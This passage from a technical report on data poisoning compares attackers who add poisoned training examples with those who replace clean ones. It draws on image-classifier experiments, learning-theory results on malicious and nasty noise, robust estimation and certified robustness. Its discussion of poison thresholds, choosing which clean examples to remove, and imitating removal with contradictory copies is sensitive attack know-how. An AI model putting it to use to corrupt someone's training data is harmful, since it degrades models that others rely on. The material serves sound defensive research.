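Lu and colleagues used their own attack, Gradient Canceling, in which the attacker first chooses the parameters that training should end at. To find harmful ones, they took a model trained on clean data and altered its parameters directly until it performed badly. A real poisoner can't edit the model this way, but the altered parameters serve as the attack's target. For logistic regression, the altered parameters reduced accuracy on the test digits from 92.35% to 21.48%.

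The attacker then needs poisoned images whose gradients cancel those of the clean images at these parameters, so that training can settle there. The attack starts from a random sample of clean training images and repeatedly adjusts their pixels, but not their labels, to bring the combined gradient closer to zero. To measure the damage, Lu and colleagues train a model from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained only on clean images.

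In the replacing version, the attack ran against a random subset of n/(1 + ε) clean images, about 97% of the total. The table gives the accuracy lost in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without poison | Loss from adding | Loss from replacing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 22.97 | 23.10 | 0.13 |
| Small neural network | 98.04% | 6.10 | 6.35 | 0.25 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 9.55 | 9.62 | 0.07 |

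The test set has 10,000 images, so replacing cost the three models another 13, 25 and 7 correct answers.

It's hard to say whether differences this small are real. Lu and colleagues give one figure for each case, without error bars. Elsewhere in the paper they give the loss from the same adding-only attack on logistic regression as 22.79 instead of 22.97. That may be a misprint with two digits swapped, but the discrepancy is larger than the gap between adding and replacing for that model. All three differences do favour replacement, which would happen by chance only one time in eight if each were equally likely to favour either method. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) gives some evidence of how much such results vary between runs. It reports standard deviations of 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 points for an older attack, run three times on the same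 kinds of model at the same ratio. That attack did much less damage, though, so its results may also have been steadier.

The expected size of the gap depends on how many poisoned images the replacing version used, which Lu and colleagues don't state. If they kept the training set at exactly its original size, poison made up 2.91% of the data in both versions. Any gap should then have been due to chance, and the replacing attacker would have needed about 3% fewer poisoned images to do the same damage.

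If the experiments instead used the same number of poisoned images for both attacks, the replacing attacker had about 3.09 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, and the adding attacker had 3. A straight line between the adding-only attack's results at ratios of 3% and 10% suggests that the extra 0.09 would make a difference of roughly 0.5 points for logistic regression, 0.05 for the small neural network and 0.14 for the convolutional network. The measured gaps are about this size, but the small neural network had the largest measured gap and the smallest predicted one.

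The experiment by Lu and colleagues supports the view that random replacement has at most a slight advantage at a ratio of 3%. They removed images only at random, so it did not test chosen replacement. They ran the test after a conference reviewer brought up replacement, and in their reply, *ICML 2023 rebuttal*, they write that random removal "may be relatively weak". The published appendix has "may not be relatively weak", which looks like a slip, because the next sentence recommends removing the most important points instead. They suggest using the method of *Datamodels* to find those points, but leave this for future work.

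### Is replacing "notably easier"?

Xu and colleagues cite this appendix when they call replacing attacks "notably easier" than adding-only ones. The two papers share three authors, Lu, Kamath and Yu. Xu and colleagues first posted their paper in 2025, and the September 2026 version still has this wording. They argue that replacing is easier because it leaves fewer clean examples and slightly raises the poison share. Both reasons are correct, but the appendix describes the resulting advantage as slight, and its figures don't support a stronger claim.

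The appendix also concerns a different kind of attack. Lu and colleagues tried to lower overall accuracy, whereas Xu and colleagues study targeted attacks, usually with a budget of 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 1%. At that budget, keeping the dataset size fixed barely raises the poison share, and their results suggest that such a small increase would have no visible effect. For the ten images they expected to be hardest to attack, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%, and the rate at 2% was 78%.

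A targeted attack could still gain from replacement if it removed images that help the model classify the target correctly. But the usual method, overwriting clean images with noisy versions of themselves, doesn't choose images on that basis. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that Xu and colleagues build on, notes that the overwritten images come from a single class, often the one the attacker wants the model to assign to the target.

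If an attacker adds noise to 500 bird images to make the model call a particular plane a bird, the training set loses 500 clean birds but keeps every clean plane. The planes that resemble the target probably do the most to keep its label correct, so an attacker who could delete those planes and insert poisoned birds might do much better. However, this would unbalance the classes, and Xu and colleagues suggest that keeping them balanced is the advantage of replacement.

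### The least poison that can produce a given model

The difference between adding and replacing matters more when an attacker needs a lot of poison. Lu and colleagues (2023) estimate how much is needed using a threshold, τ, which is the smallest poison ratio at which training can settle at a given set of target parameters. Anyone with the clean data and the target parameters can calculate τ without training a model.

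In two-class logistic regression, scaling up all the target parameters by the same small factor would leave the model's answers unchanged but make it more confident in them. Let a be the rate at which this scaling would raise the average loss on the clean data, which equals the inner product of the target parameters with the clean gradient. When the target model gets many clean examples wrong, a is usually positive, because confident mistakes add more to the loss than hesitant ones. The clean data then push the parameters towards smaller values, and the poison has to push equally hard in the opposite direction.

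A poisoned example pulls towards more confidence if the model already gives it the attacker's label. But this pull fades as the model becomes sure of the label. It is strongest when the model gives the label a probability of about 78%, and even then it is only about 0.278. With ε poisoned examples for each clean one, the poison can therefore supply at most 0.278ε, which gives

τ = a / 0.278,

or zero if a is negative.

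An attacker who can only add data needs a ratio of poisoned to clean points of at least τ. An attacker who replaces randomly chosen points needs the same share of poison in the final training set, and so must replace at least τ/(1 + τ) of the original data. The table applies this conversion to the targets in Lu and colleagues' main experiments.

| Model and images | Accuracy lost at the target parameters | τ, for adding | Threshold for random replacement | Accuracy lost after adding 3% |
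|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 70.87 | 1.15 | 53.5% | 22.97 |
| Small neural network, digits | 20.03 | 2.48 | 71.3% | 6.10 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 24.78 | 0.98 | 49.5% | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 56.3% | 13.73 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 1.08 | 51.9% | 13.22 |

An attacker aiming at the logistic-regression target would have to add 11,500 poisoned digits for every 10,000 clean ones, or replace about 5,350 of the clean ones, less than half as many.

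These thresholds are only approximate, because Lu and colleagues calculated them with the constant for two classes, 0.278, although the digits have ten. The bound they prove for ten classes is about a quarter as large. For the logistic-regression target, that bound is a ratio of about 0.29, or 22% to 23% of the set under random replacement. They used the two-class constant because it predicted their results better. When they added poison at a ratio equal to τ, the logistic-regression model lost 69.66 points, almost as much as at the target parameters.

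A threshold also applies only to one exact set of parameters. Less poison than the threshold can still do a lot of harm by making training settle on different parameters, as the last column of the table shows. Lu and colleagues found that halving the logistic-regression target's parameters, which leaves its predictions unchanged but makes it less confident, lowered τ from 1.15 to 0.54. At a ratio of 3%, aiming at the halved target reduced the model's accuracy by 44.11 points, compared with 22.97 for the original target. The better choice of target parameters therefore increased the accuracy loss by 21 points, while random replacement increased it by 0.13.

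Targeted attacks have much lower thresholds. Xu and colleagues changed a clean model's parameters in a single step, just far enough to alter its answer on one image, then calculated τ for the changed model. On CIFAR-10, the averages for different pairs of classes ranged from about 0.04% to 0.34%, or roughly 20 to 170 images. The theorem applies to an attacker who adds data, while Xu and colleagues' attacker replaces it, but even for the highest of these averages, random replacement would reduce the number of images by less than one.

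Only an attacker who replaces data can remove the last clean examples, and removing them can sharply reduce accuracy. In a 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues used an existing method that adds noise to images so that a model learns to associate the noise with the labels and neglects the rest of the picture. When 80% of the training images carried the noise, a ResNet-18 classified 86.85% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.95% without any noise. When all the training images carried it, accuracy fell to 19.93%.

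### How choosing what to remove could lower the threshold

The formula for τ also allows an estimate of what chosen replacement might achieve. Lu and colleagues did not test the estimate derived below.

The pull a is an average over the clean examples, and some of them pull much harder than others. Let ρ be the average pull of the removed examples divided by the average pull of all the clean ones. If the attacker replaces m of n examples, the total clean pull falls from na to na − mρa, and the poison has to cancel what remains. It can supply at most 0.278m, so the attacker needs

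m/n ≥ τ / (1 + ρτ).

Random removal corresponds to ρ = 1 and again gives a threshold of τ/(1 + τ). For the logistic-regression target with τ = 1.15, the threshold falls from 53.5% to 34.8% if the removed examples pull twice as hard as the average, and to 17.0% if they pull five times as hard. In the last case, the remaining clean examples have a τ of about 0.21, because the examples that pulled hardest against the attack are gone.

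In the three-point example, an attacker wants to raise the share of positive labels from 67% to 80%. There τ is about 0.66, and the negative examples pull exactly six times as hard as the average. The formula gives a threshold of 13.3%, or 400 of the 3,000 examples, and counting labels gives the same answer.

The estimate is less certain for real images because it includes the pull in only one direction, along the target parameters, while the poison has to cancel the clean gradient in every direction. The attacker would also have to find enough clean images with an unusually strong pull. Still, the estimate suggests why a test that removes random images is weak evidence about removing chosen ones. At a ratio of 3%, replacing random images reduces the total clean pull by 3%, while replacing images with five times the average pull reduces it by 15%.

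### Why equal percentages can mean different attacks

Comparisons between attacks usually start with the poisoning budget, which papers calculate in different ways. In their 2022 and 2023 papers, Lu and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, also add poison to an intact training set, but divide by the total after the attack. For a set of 1,000 clean examples, a budget of 20% would mean 200 poisoned examples by the first method and 250 by the second. The difference is negligible at 1%, but it is larger when attackers control a large part of the data, a case that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues deliberately include.

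A percentage budget can also be misread if the clean training set is smaller than the full dataset. In 2022, Lu and colleagues set aside 30% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for validation, so their 3% budget meant adding 1,050 poisoned images to the remaining 35,000, not 1,500 to the full 50,000. The table converts this budget and two from Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark to common units. The last column gives the poison's share of the final training images in the class or classes it belongs to.

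| Experiment | n | m | r | Poison ratio | Poison share | Share within affected classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues (2022), CIFAR-10 | 35,000 | 1,050 | 0 | 3% | 2.91% | About 2.9% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, CIFAR-10 subset | 2,500 | 25 | 25 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, full TinyImageNet | 100,000 | 250 | 250 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 50% |

The TinyImageNet attack alters the smallest share of the whole dataset but the largest share of a single class. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 500 images each, and all 250 poisoned images in a trial come from one class, which is half of that class. In the CIFAR-10 subset, the attacker alters 25 of a class's 250 images. Lu and colleagues began with the first 3% of their training images and kept the labels, which should spread the poison over all ten classes.

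Class sizes can also affect comparisons between adding and replacing data. Adding 500 poisoned birds to CIFAR-10 raises the share of birds in the training set from 10% to 10.9%, while applying noise to 500 existing birds leaves it at 10%. A comparison between these two attacks would therefore also measure the effect of training on more birds, which may make the model slightly more likely to classify an uncertain image as a bird.

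#### The same percentage of a larger set

Even when poisoning ratios use the same denominator, an attack's effectiveness can depend on the size of the training set. In their 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues tested two older indiscriminate attacks on images of the digits 1 and 7 at a constant ratio of 3%. Both became less effective as the training set grew. Earlier researchers had often used small sets. One of the two attacks was originally tested with 100 training images, where 3% is three images, and the other with 1,000. After Lu and colleagues set aside validation images from the full set of digits, 3% of the remainder was 1,260 images. On that set, the second attack took 239 hours to produce its poison and lowered a small neural network's accuracy by only 0.37 points.

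Schwarzschild and colleagues did a similar test with targeted and backdoor attacks, keeping the budget at 1% while changing the size of the training set. They found no consistent trend. The *Poison Frogs!* attack looked stronger at some sizes, while Zhu and colleagues' attack, which surrounds the target with several poisoned images in the network's internal representation, looked stronger at others. There is no general way to convert a success rate on 2,500 images into one on 50,000.

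#### What the attacker knows and how the victim trains

Knowledge of the victim's model makes a much larger difference. In the benchmark, the attacker designs poison for one pretrained network, and the researchers test it on that network and on others with different designs. On the CIFAR-10 subset, the strongest attack succeeded 85% of the time against the known network and 8.5% of the time against the others, with the same 25 poisoned images. On TinyImageNet, its success rate fell from 100% to 10.5%. Indiscriminate attacks can also transfer poorly to other models. In Lu and colleagues' 2022 experiments, poison designed for logistic regression lowered that model's accuracy by 2.79 points but the small neural network's by only 0.12.

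The victim's training method also affects an attack's success. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured success rates of 92% for the *Poison Frogs!* attack and 88% for Zhu and colleagues' attack under their original conditions. These rates fell to 51% and 19% when the victim used a more common training algorithm and randomly flipped and cropped the images, as most practitioners do. Limiting how far the attacker may alter an image also weakens attacks. Lu and colleagues found in 2023 that Gradient Canceling's damage to logistic regression at a ratio of 3% fell by half, to 11.28 points, when the poisoned pixels had to stay within the range of the clean ones.

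Experiments that look the same can produce very different results. Schwarzschild and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both tested gradient matching, a targeted attack that designs its poison so that training on it moves the parameters in the direction that would make the model mislabel the target. Both trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the training set. The first group measured a success rate of 26% and the second an average of 79%.

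Several differences could explain the gap. Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged over three network designs, only one of which the attacker knew, while Xu and colleagues' attacker always knew the design. The first group trained for 200 passes through the data and the second for 40. Schwarzschild and colleagues also drew their targets at random, whereas Xu and colleagues' average covers the first 100 planes in the test set.

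Xu and colleagues show that the choice of targets alone can greatly change an attack's success rate. They trained many networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly during training. Among planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images most often classified correctly and 94% of the time on the 50 least often classified correctly. They recommend reporting success on the hardest targets, because an average over random targets mostly reflects how many easy ones it includes.

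Nobody could detect the effect of random replacement by comparing published success rates. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for most of their tests, compared with 10 to 50 in several of the original papers. Even with 100 trials, the standard error is 5 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. Detecting a difference of one percentage point with 80% probability would take about 39,000 independent trials of each attack. Using the same targets and starting parameters for both versions would reduce this number because differences between targets would cancel out.

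### What a paper should report

Three pieces of information would let readers convert most poisoning budgets and see whether two attacks are comparable:

- The counts n, m and r, after any subsampling and after setting aside validation data. Lu and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a 70% training split of the 60,000 digits but also refers to a training set of 60,000, so its 3% could mean either 1,260 or 1,800 poisoned images.
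- Who or what determined which clean examples disappeared. They might be a random sample, the originals of the poisoned images, or examples that the attacker selected because removing them helps.
- Whether the length of training was fixed, and in what unit. With a fixed number of passes through the data, an adding-only attack also gives the model more training steps, which a fixed number of steps prevents.

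Counts for each class would help too, especially in targeted attacks, along with a statement of what the attacker knows about the victim's model.

A line or two would be enough to describe the setup of Xu and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiments: n = 50,000, m = r = 500, each poisoned image replaced its own original, and training lasted 40 passes. A reader could then work out that adding the same poison without removing any images would give a training set of 50,500, and that 40 passes would include 20,000 more image presentations, an increase of 1%.

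## What theory proves about adding and replacing

Lu and colleagues did not test attacks in which the attacker chooses which examples to replace, but theorists have studied them for more than twenty years. Their theorems concern the worst attack on the best possible learner. In this setting, choosing the examples can roughly double the damage that a small budget does. In some specially constructed problems, it makes an easy learning task impossible.

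### Malicious and nasty noise

Most of these theorems are about probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In this setting, an unknown target rule gives every input one of two labels, and the learner knows which class of rules the target belongs to. The learner receives independent examples from some distribution of inputs. It succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a rule that mislabels few new inputs from the same distribution.

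Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare two adversaries who rewrite part of the data:

- Under malicious noise, a biased coin decides for each example whether the adversary may replace it with anything they like. The coin comes up heads with probability η, the noise rate. The adversary knows the earlier examples but not the later ones.
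- Under nasty noise, the adversary sees all n clean examples and then selects which ones to replace. The number of replacements varies as it would with the coin and averages ηn.

With 1,000 examples and a noise rate η of 10%, both adversaries rewrite about 100 examples. But malicious noise behaves like adding, because coin flips decide which examples are replaced, regardless of their content. The remaining 900 or so are therefore a random sample of clean data. The learner would face the same mixture if it had collected 900 clean examples and the adversary had added 100. Malicious noise is random replacement, with η as the poison share, while nasty noise is chosen replacement, because the adversary picks which examples to replace.

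### The lowest error a learner can guarantee

If computing time doesn't matter, a learner can try every rule in the class and keep the one that agrees with the most examples. Blanc and colleagues point out that this keeps the error within a constant multiple of η under both kinds of noise. For almost any class of rules, the lowest error that a deterministic rule can guarantee is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise, or 11.1% and 20% at a noise rate of 10%.

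Both figures follow from a situation in which two rules fit the data equally well. Suppose two possible target rules disagree only about one stock email, which makes up a large share of the data. If the attacker can get half of its copies labelled "spam" and half "genuine", the data look the same whichever rule is correct. A deterministic rule must give every copy the same label, and that label is wrong under one of the two targets. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents this kind of argument, called the method of induced distributions, as a standard way to prove that noise makes learning impossible.

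The attacker does the most damage when the email is as common as the budget allows. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who adds 100 examples to an intact set of 1,000.

| Attack on 1,000 clean examples | Copies of the email before the attack | Correct copies left | Wrong copies | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| Replace 100 at random | 111 | 100 | 100 | 11.1% |
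| Replace 100 chosen examples | 200 | 100 | 100 | 20% |

In terms of the poison ratio ε, the three errors are ε, ε/(1 − ε) and 2ε. At a ratio of 10%, the error from chosen replacement is 10 percentage points higher than the error from adding. The fixed size of the set accounts for 1.1 of those points and the choice of examples for 8.9, the same split as for the median.

A learner that answers at random can do better, because it would be wrong about the stock email only half the time, while ordinary models can do much worse. In this example, adding poisoned data at a ratio of 3% would force an error of only 3%, but Lu and colleagues' attack at that ratio lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 23 points. The doubling from ε to 2ε therefore doesn't predict how much more damage chosen replacement would do to an ordinary model.

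### Learners that work for every distribution

Trying every rule usually takes far too long. Blanc and colleagues therefore ask what can be done by efficient learners, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. There was some reason to think nasty noise would be harder for these learners than malicious noise. Researchers had general methods for making learners tolerate malicious noise, but nobody had shown that these methods also worked for nasty noise.

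The answer depends on whether the learner has to work for every distribution of inputs. If it does, the two kinds of noise are almost equally hard. Suppose an efficient learner guarantees an error of e under malicious noise at rate η. Blanc and colleagues show how to turn it into an efficient learner whose error under nasty noise at the same rate is at most about

e(1 − η) + η.

With η = 10% and e = 11.1%, this gives 20%, which is the lowest error that a deterministic rule can guarantee anyway.

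This is because removing data amounts to changing the distribution. Suppose an attacker deletes every email about invoices, 10% of the total, and inserts the same amount of poison. The remaining clean emails are a fair sample from a distribution without invoice emails. The learner's guarantee covers that distribution too, so the learner's error on it is at most 11.1%. In the worst case, the learner also mislabels every invoice email, which makes its overall error 0.9 × 11.1% + 10%, or 20%.

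This argument covers an attacker who chooses what to delete based only on the distribution. To handle an attacker who sees the sample before choosing, Blanc and colleagues rely on Blanc and Valiant's subsampling theorem.

With clean data, a learner can make failure unlikely by splitting its examples into parts, training on each part, and testing the resulting rules on a part it has held back. Blanc and colleagues also prove that this method can fail against a nasty adversary, who sees all the parts at once and can coordinate the corruptions, and they replace it with one that works.

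The theorem applies only to learners with a guarantee that holds for every distribution, which standard neural-network training lacks. A real spam filter trained without any invoices might also do worse on other emails.

### A fixed distribution and a secret key

This argument fails when the learner needs to work for only one known distribution, because the deletions may produce a distribution that the learner's guarantee doesn't cover. Blanc and colleagues prove that the gap can then be arbitrarily large. For any factor r, they construct a class of rules that an efficient learner can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient learner can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r, when guessing would give 50%. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard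 to reverse.

Each rule in the class has a secret key. For some inputs, the labels form an encoded message from which the learner can work out the key, with each bit of the message repeated many times. For the rest, the labels come from a function that looks random to anyone without the key. A learner that can't recover the key can therefore only guess the labels of most inputs.

An attacker who can only add data cannot remove the examples that show a bit's correct value. They can add examples that show the opposite value, but this only erases the bit, and the learner can detect the tampering because the values conflict. An attacker who chooses what to replace can swap the correct examples for wrong ones, which flips the bit without leaving conflicting values for the learner to detect.

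The encoding exploits this difference by writing every message almost entirely in 0s. An attacker who replaces data only has to flip the few 1s, which leaves the learner with all 0s whatever the message was. If 10 of 1,000 bits are 1s, for example, ten flips destroy all the information, while ten erasures leave 990 bits known to be correct. The learner can recover the message even after far more erasures, by narrowing it down to a short list of candidates and testing each one on the inputs whose labels depend on the key.

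This result is consistent with the one for learners that must handle every distribution. No efficient learner could do that for this class, because one of the distributions contains only the random-looking inputs.

The construction is artificial, and ordinary data don't contain a hidden key that determines most of the labels. A weaker version of the effect could still occur when a few rare examples carry information that the rest of the data lacks. An attacker who could delete those examples might do damage that adding the same number of poisoned examples would not.

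### Imitating removal with contradictory copies

An attacker who can only add data can sometimes cancel a clean example by inserting a copy of it with the opposite label. This works perfectly against algorithms that, in Blanc and colleagues' terms, ignore contradictory examples. Adding any input twice, once with each label, doesn't change the output of such an algorithm. A learner has this property automatically if it uses the data only to estimate averages of g(x)·y, where x is an input and y is its label, +1 or −1, because a contradictory pair contributes g(x) − g(x) = 0.

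For example, suppose a training set contains five emails. Those with 1, 2 and 4 links are genuine, and those with 7 and 9 links are spam. A replacing attacker swaps the genuine 1-link email for a 10-link email with the label "genuine". An adding-only attacker can imitate this with two insertions:

1. a 1-link email with the label "spam", which contradicts the genuine one
2. a 10-link email with the label "genuine"

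The set now contains seven emails. A learner that discards the contradictory pair is left with the same five emails that the replacing attacker would have produced.

The table shows the effect on the simple link-count learner from the ten-email example. The attacker again wants to raise the cut-off.

| Attack | Emails | Cut-off if the learner keeps contradictory pairs | Cut-off if it discards them |
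|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Replace the genuine 1-link email | 5 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Add the contradictory copy and the 10-link email | 7 | 4.96 | 6.67 |
| Add two 10-link emails with the label "genuine" | 7 | 6.70 | 6.70 |

If the learner keeps contradictory pairs, the imitation backfires because the 1-link spam lowers the average for spam, which leaves the cut-off lower than before the attack. Against either learner, the attacker would do better to add two 10-link emails. The imitation is useful mainly because it limits how much more an attacker can achieve by replacing data than by adding it.

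Imitating a replacement takes two additions, one to cancel the old example and one to insert the new one. Blanc and colleagues use this to prove that if an efficient learner ignores contradictory examples and tolerates malicious noise at rate η, it can be converted into an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2 on the same distribution. For such learners, choosing what to remove helps an attacker at most about as much as doubling the amount of data they can corrupt.

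They also prove that no smaller factor works in general, again assuming one-way functions exist. The proof uses another class of rules with an encoded key. To flip a bit, the adding attacker inserts two wrong copies of an example, one to cancel the correct copy and one to take its place, while the replacing attacker only has to change one example.

Ignoring contradictions can make a learner less robust. In the problem with the unlimited gap, a learner can use contradictions to tell which bits the attacker has erased, and it would tolerate less malicious noise if it ignored them. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether this is true of any natural problem.

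Ordinary training doesn't ignore contradictory pairs. In logistic regression, each example pulls on the model in proportion to the difference between its label and the predicted probability. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the clean example pulls with a strength of 0.1, and a contradictory copy pulls the other way with a strength of 0.9. At that point in training, inserting the copy has nine times the effect of deleting the original, though the ratio changes as the model adjusts. In the *Datamodels* experiments, relabelling 35 images likewise had as much effect as deleting 250. Against models like these, an attacker may lose less from being unable to delete examples than the factor of two suggests.

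### Contamination models for estimation

Similar questions arise when estimating a quantity, such as a mean, from contaminated data. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) compares three models of contamination. Papers in this area usually use ε for the contaminated share, but this report uses η to avoid confusion with the poison ratio.

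- In Huber contamination, the data come from the mixture of clean data and poison described earlier, (1 − η)F + ηH, and the adversary chooses H.
- In total-variation contamination, the adversary may move a fraction η of the clean distribution's probability from anywhere to anywhere else, and the data come from the result.
- In strong contamination, the adversary inspects a clean sample and edits any fraction η of it.

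These models differ in whether the adversary can choose which data is removed and in how much the adversary knows. Deng and colleagues use "data-oblivious" for what is usually called an oblivious adversary and "data-aware" for what is usually called an adaptive one.

| Model | Clean examples that disappear | What the adversary sees |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | None, or a random sample | The distribution |
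| Malicious noise | A random sample | The distribution and earlier examples |
| Adaptive adding | None | The whole sample |
| Total-variation contamination | Chosen | The distribution |
| Nasty noise and strong contamination | Chosen | The whole sample |

Papers don't use these names consistently. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) uses "strong contamination" for an adversary who sees the clean sample but can only add to it.

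In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc and colleagues prove that the first three models in the table are equivalent when the number of possible examples is finite. The proof relies on the random subsampling described earlier, but statistical-query algorithms don't need it. These algorithms use the data only through estimates of averages, such as the average of x² over the distribution. Blanc and colleagues show that seeing the sample gives an adversary almost no advantage against them, whether it adds, removes or replaces examples.

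### Estimating the mean of a Gaussian

The gap between adding and replacing also appears in a natural problem, estimating the mean of a Gaussian (normal) distribution in many dimensions. Suppose the coordinates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. With unlimited computing time, an estimator can keep its error proportional to η in all three contamination models. One such estimator is the Tukey median, which stays near the middle of the data in every direction. But checking every direction takes time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

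An efficient algorithm from 2016 reached an error of order η√log(1/η) under strong contamination. It finds directions in which the data vary more than they should and discards points far from the center along those directions. However, a small fraction of the clean points also lie about √log(1/η) standard deviations from the mean, so an adversary can hide poison at that distance. If the poison there makes up a fraction η of the data, it shifts the average by about η√log(1/η).

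Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues eliminated the extra factor for adversaries who only add data. Their algorithm examines many perpendicular directions at once. A clean point may lie far out in one direction but rarely in many, so points that lie far out in many directions are probably poison. Removing them leaves only a few suspicious directions, which the algorithm can search exhaustively. When only the mean is unknown, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its error is at most about √2 times the lowest possible. It must discard very few clean points, because discarding a fraction η of them would have the same effect as an adversary removing them.

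The extra √log(1/η) factor returns when the adversary can remove data. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, prove that under total-variation contamination, no polynomial-time statistical-query algorithm can do substantially better than η√log(1/η). The bound also applies to strong contamination, where the adversary is at least as powerful.

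An adversary who both adds and removes data can disguise a shift in the mean by making the average, the variance and several higher moments (averages of higher powers) match those of a Gaussian with a different mean. An algorithm then has to estimate still higher moments to detect the tampering, and the number of moments grows quickly with the dimension. With 1,000 coordinates, there are about 10¹² combinations at the fourth power.

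The barrier concerns computing time, since a slower algorithm in the same paper reaches an error of order η. It also does not rule out a fast algorithm that uses the data in some way other than statistical queries. However, statistical queries cover most standard techniques, and in their 2024 paper Diakonikolas and colleagues still treat the barrier as evidence that the problem is hard.

The gap is modest in practice. Ignoring constants, √log(1/η) is about 1.5 when η is 10%, 2.1 when it is 1%, and 3.7 when it is one in a million. The gap depends on the clean data being Gaussian, or close to it in certain respects. For the broader family of distributions whose tails are as thin as a Gaussian's, Huber contamination can force an error of order η√log(1/η), even in one dimension. An attacker who only adds data can then do as much damage, up to a constant factor, as one who replaces it.

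### Learning a whole distribution

A learner may instead have to approximate the entire distribution that produced the data, knowing only that it belongs to a certain class. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (Ben-David, Bie and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible, however long the computation takes. It measures error by total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn the learner's estimate into the true distribution.

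Oblivious adding never makes a learnable class of distributions unlearnable. If a learner can approximate every distribution in the class from clean data, another learner can approximate each one to within about 2η when a share η of the data is poison. Roughly, the second learner runs the original on every large subset of the sample, at least one of which contains only clean examples, and uses a statistical test to select a good result. With 20 examples, 2 of them poisoned, there are 190 ways to leave two out. With 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, there are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to leave out 100, so the method is impractical.

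Trying subsets cannot bring back examples that an adversary has removed. Ben-David and colleagues construct a class in which this is fatal. Each distribution in the class has three parts:

- Most of the probability lies on one point that all the distributions share.
- A fraction of about 1/j is spread evenly over some finite set of points, which may be arbitrarily large.
- A much smaller fraction, 1/g(j), lies on a marker point that belongs to this distribution alone.

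With clean data, a learner looks for the marker, which identifies the distribution exactly. If no marker appears in a large enough sample, j must be large, and the shared point alone approximates the distribution well. If an adversary removes the markers, the learner must infer an arbitrarily large set from a limited number of its members, which is impossible.

Suppose that j = 10 and g(j) = 1,000. The adversary removes only 0.1% of the probability, but by Ben-David and colleagues' formula, no fixed sample size can reliably bring the error below about 1.2%, which is about 12 times the probability removed. With j = 100 and g(j) = 1,000,000, the ratio of error to probability removed is about 1,250. There is no upper limit on this ratio.

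Ben-David and colleagues also prove that if a class remains learnable when an adversary removes data, it remains learnable when the adversary both adds and removes data.

The guarantee for adding holds only if the adversary can't see the sample. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) prove in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* that an adaptive adversary, which sees the sample, can make the same kind of class unlearnable by adding data alone. It reverses the removal attack by inserting the points that a removing adversary would have deleted from a different distribution's sample. In this class, those points are a false marker for a distribution that fits the rest of the sample. An oblivious adversary, which doesn't see the sample, has to pick the false marker in advance, and the sample will usually contain points that rule it out.

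This is consistent with the equivalence between oblivious and adaptive adding, because that result requires a finite number of possible examples. The larger sample it needs grows with the logarithm of that number, and the distributions Lechner and colleagues study can involve unlimited numbers of points.

Real data are always finite in this sense. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values of 8 bits each, so there are 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible images, a number whose base-2 logarithm is only 24,576. Lechner and colleagues call their problem "somewhat contrived". For image classifiers and other ordinary models, their theorem does not rule out random subsampling as a defence against adaptive adding, although the larger sample it needs may be impractical to collect.

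## How robustness guarantees count a replaced example

Most of the theorems in the previous section concern the best learner anyone could build. A company that has already trained a classifier usually wants to know only how many training examples an attacker would have to change to alter the classifier's answer for one particular photograph. A certificate is a number of changes proved to be too few to do this. If the certificate for a photograph is 9, no attack that makes nine or fewer changes can alter the answer, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

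What counts as one change differs between papers. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use the symmetric difference, which is the number of examples that appear in only one of the two training sets. A replacement then counts as two changes, because the old example appears only in the clean set and the new one only in the poisoned set. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, take the size of the larger set and subtract the number of examples the two sets share, so a replacement counts as one. The two methods give these totals for attacks on the set of ten emails:

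| Attack | Symmetric difference | Jia and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|
| Insert two emails | 2 | 2 |
| Delete two emails | 2 | 2 |
| Replace two emails | 4 | 2 |
| Flip two labels | 4 | 2 |
| Delete one email and insert two | 3 | 2 |

### Split the data, train many models, take a vote

Levine and Feizi's method builds a classifier out of k separate models:

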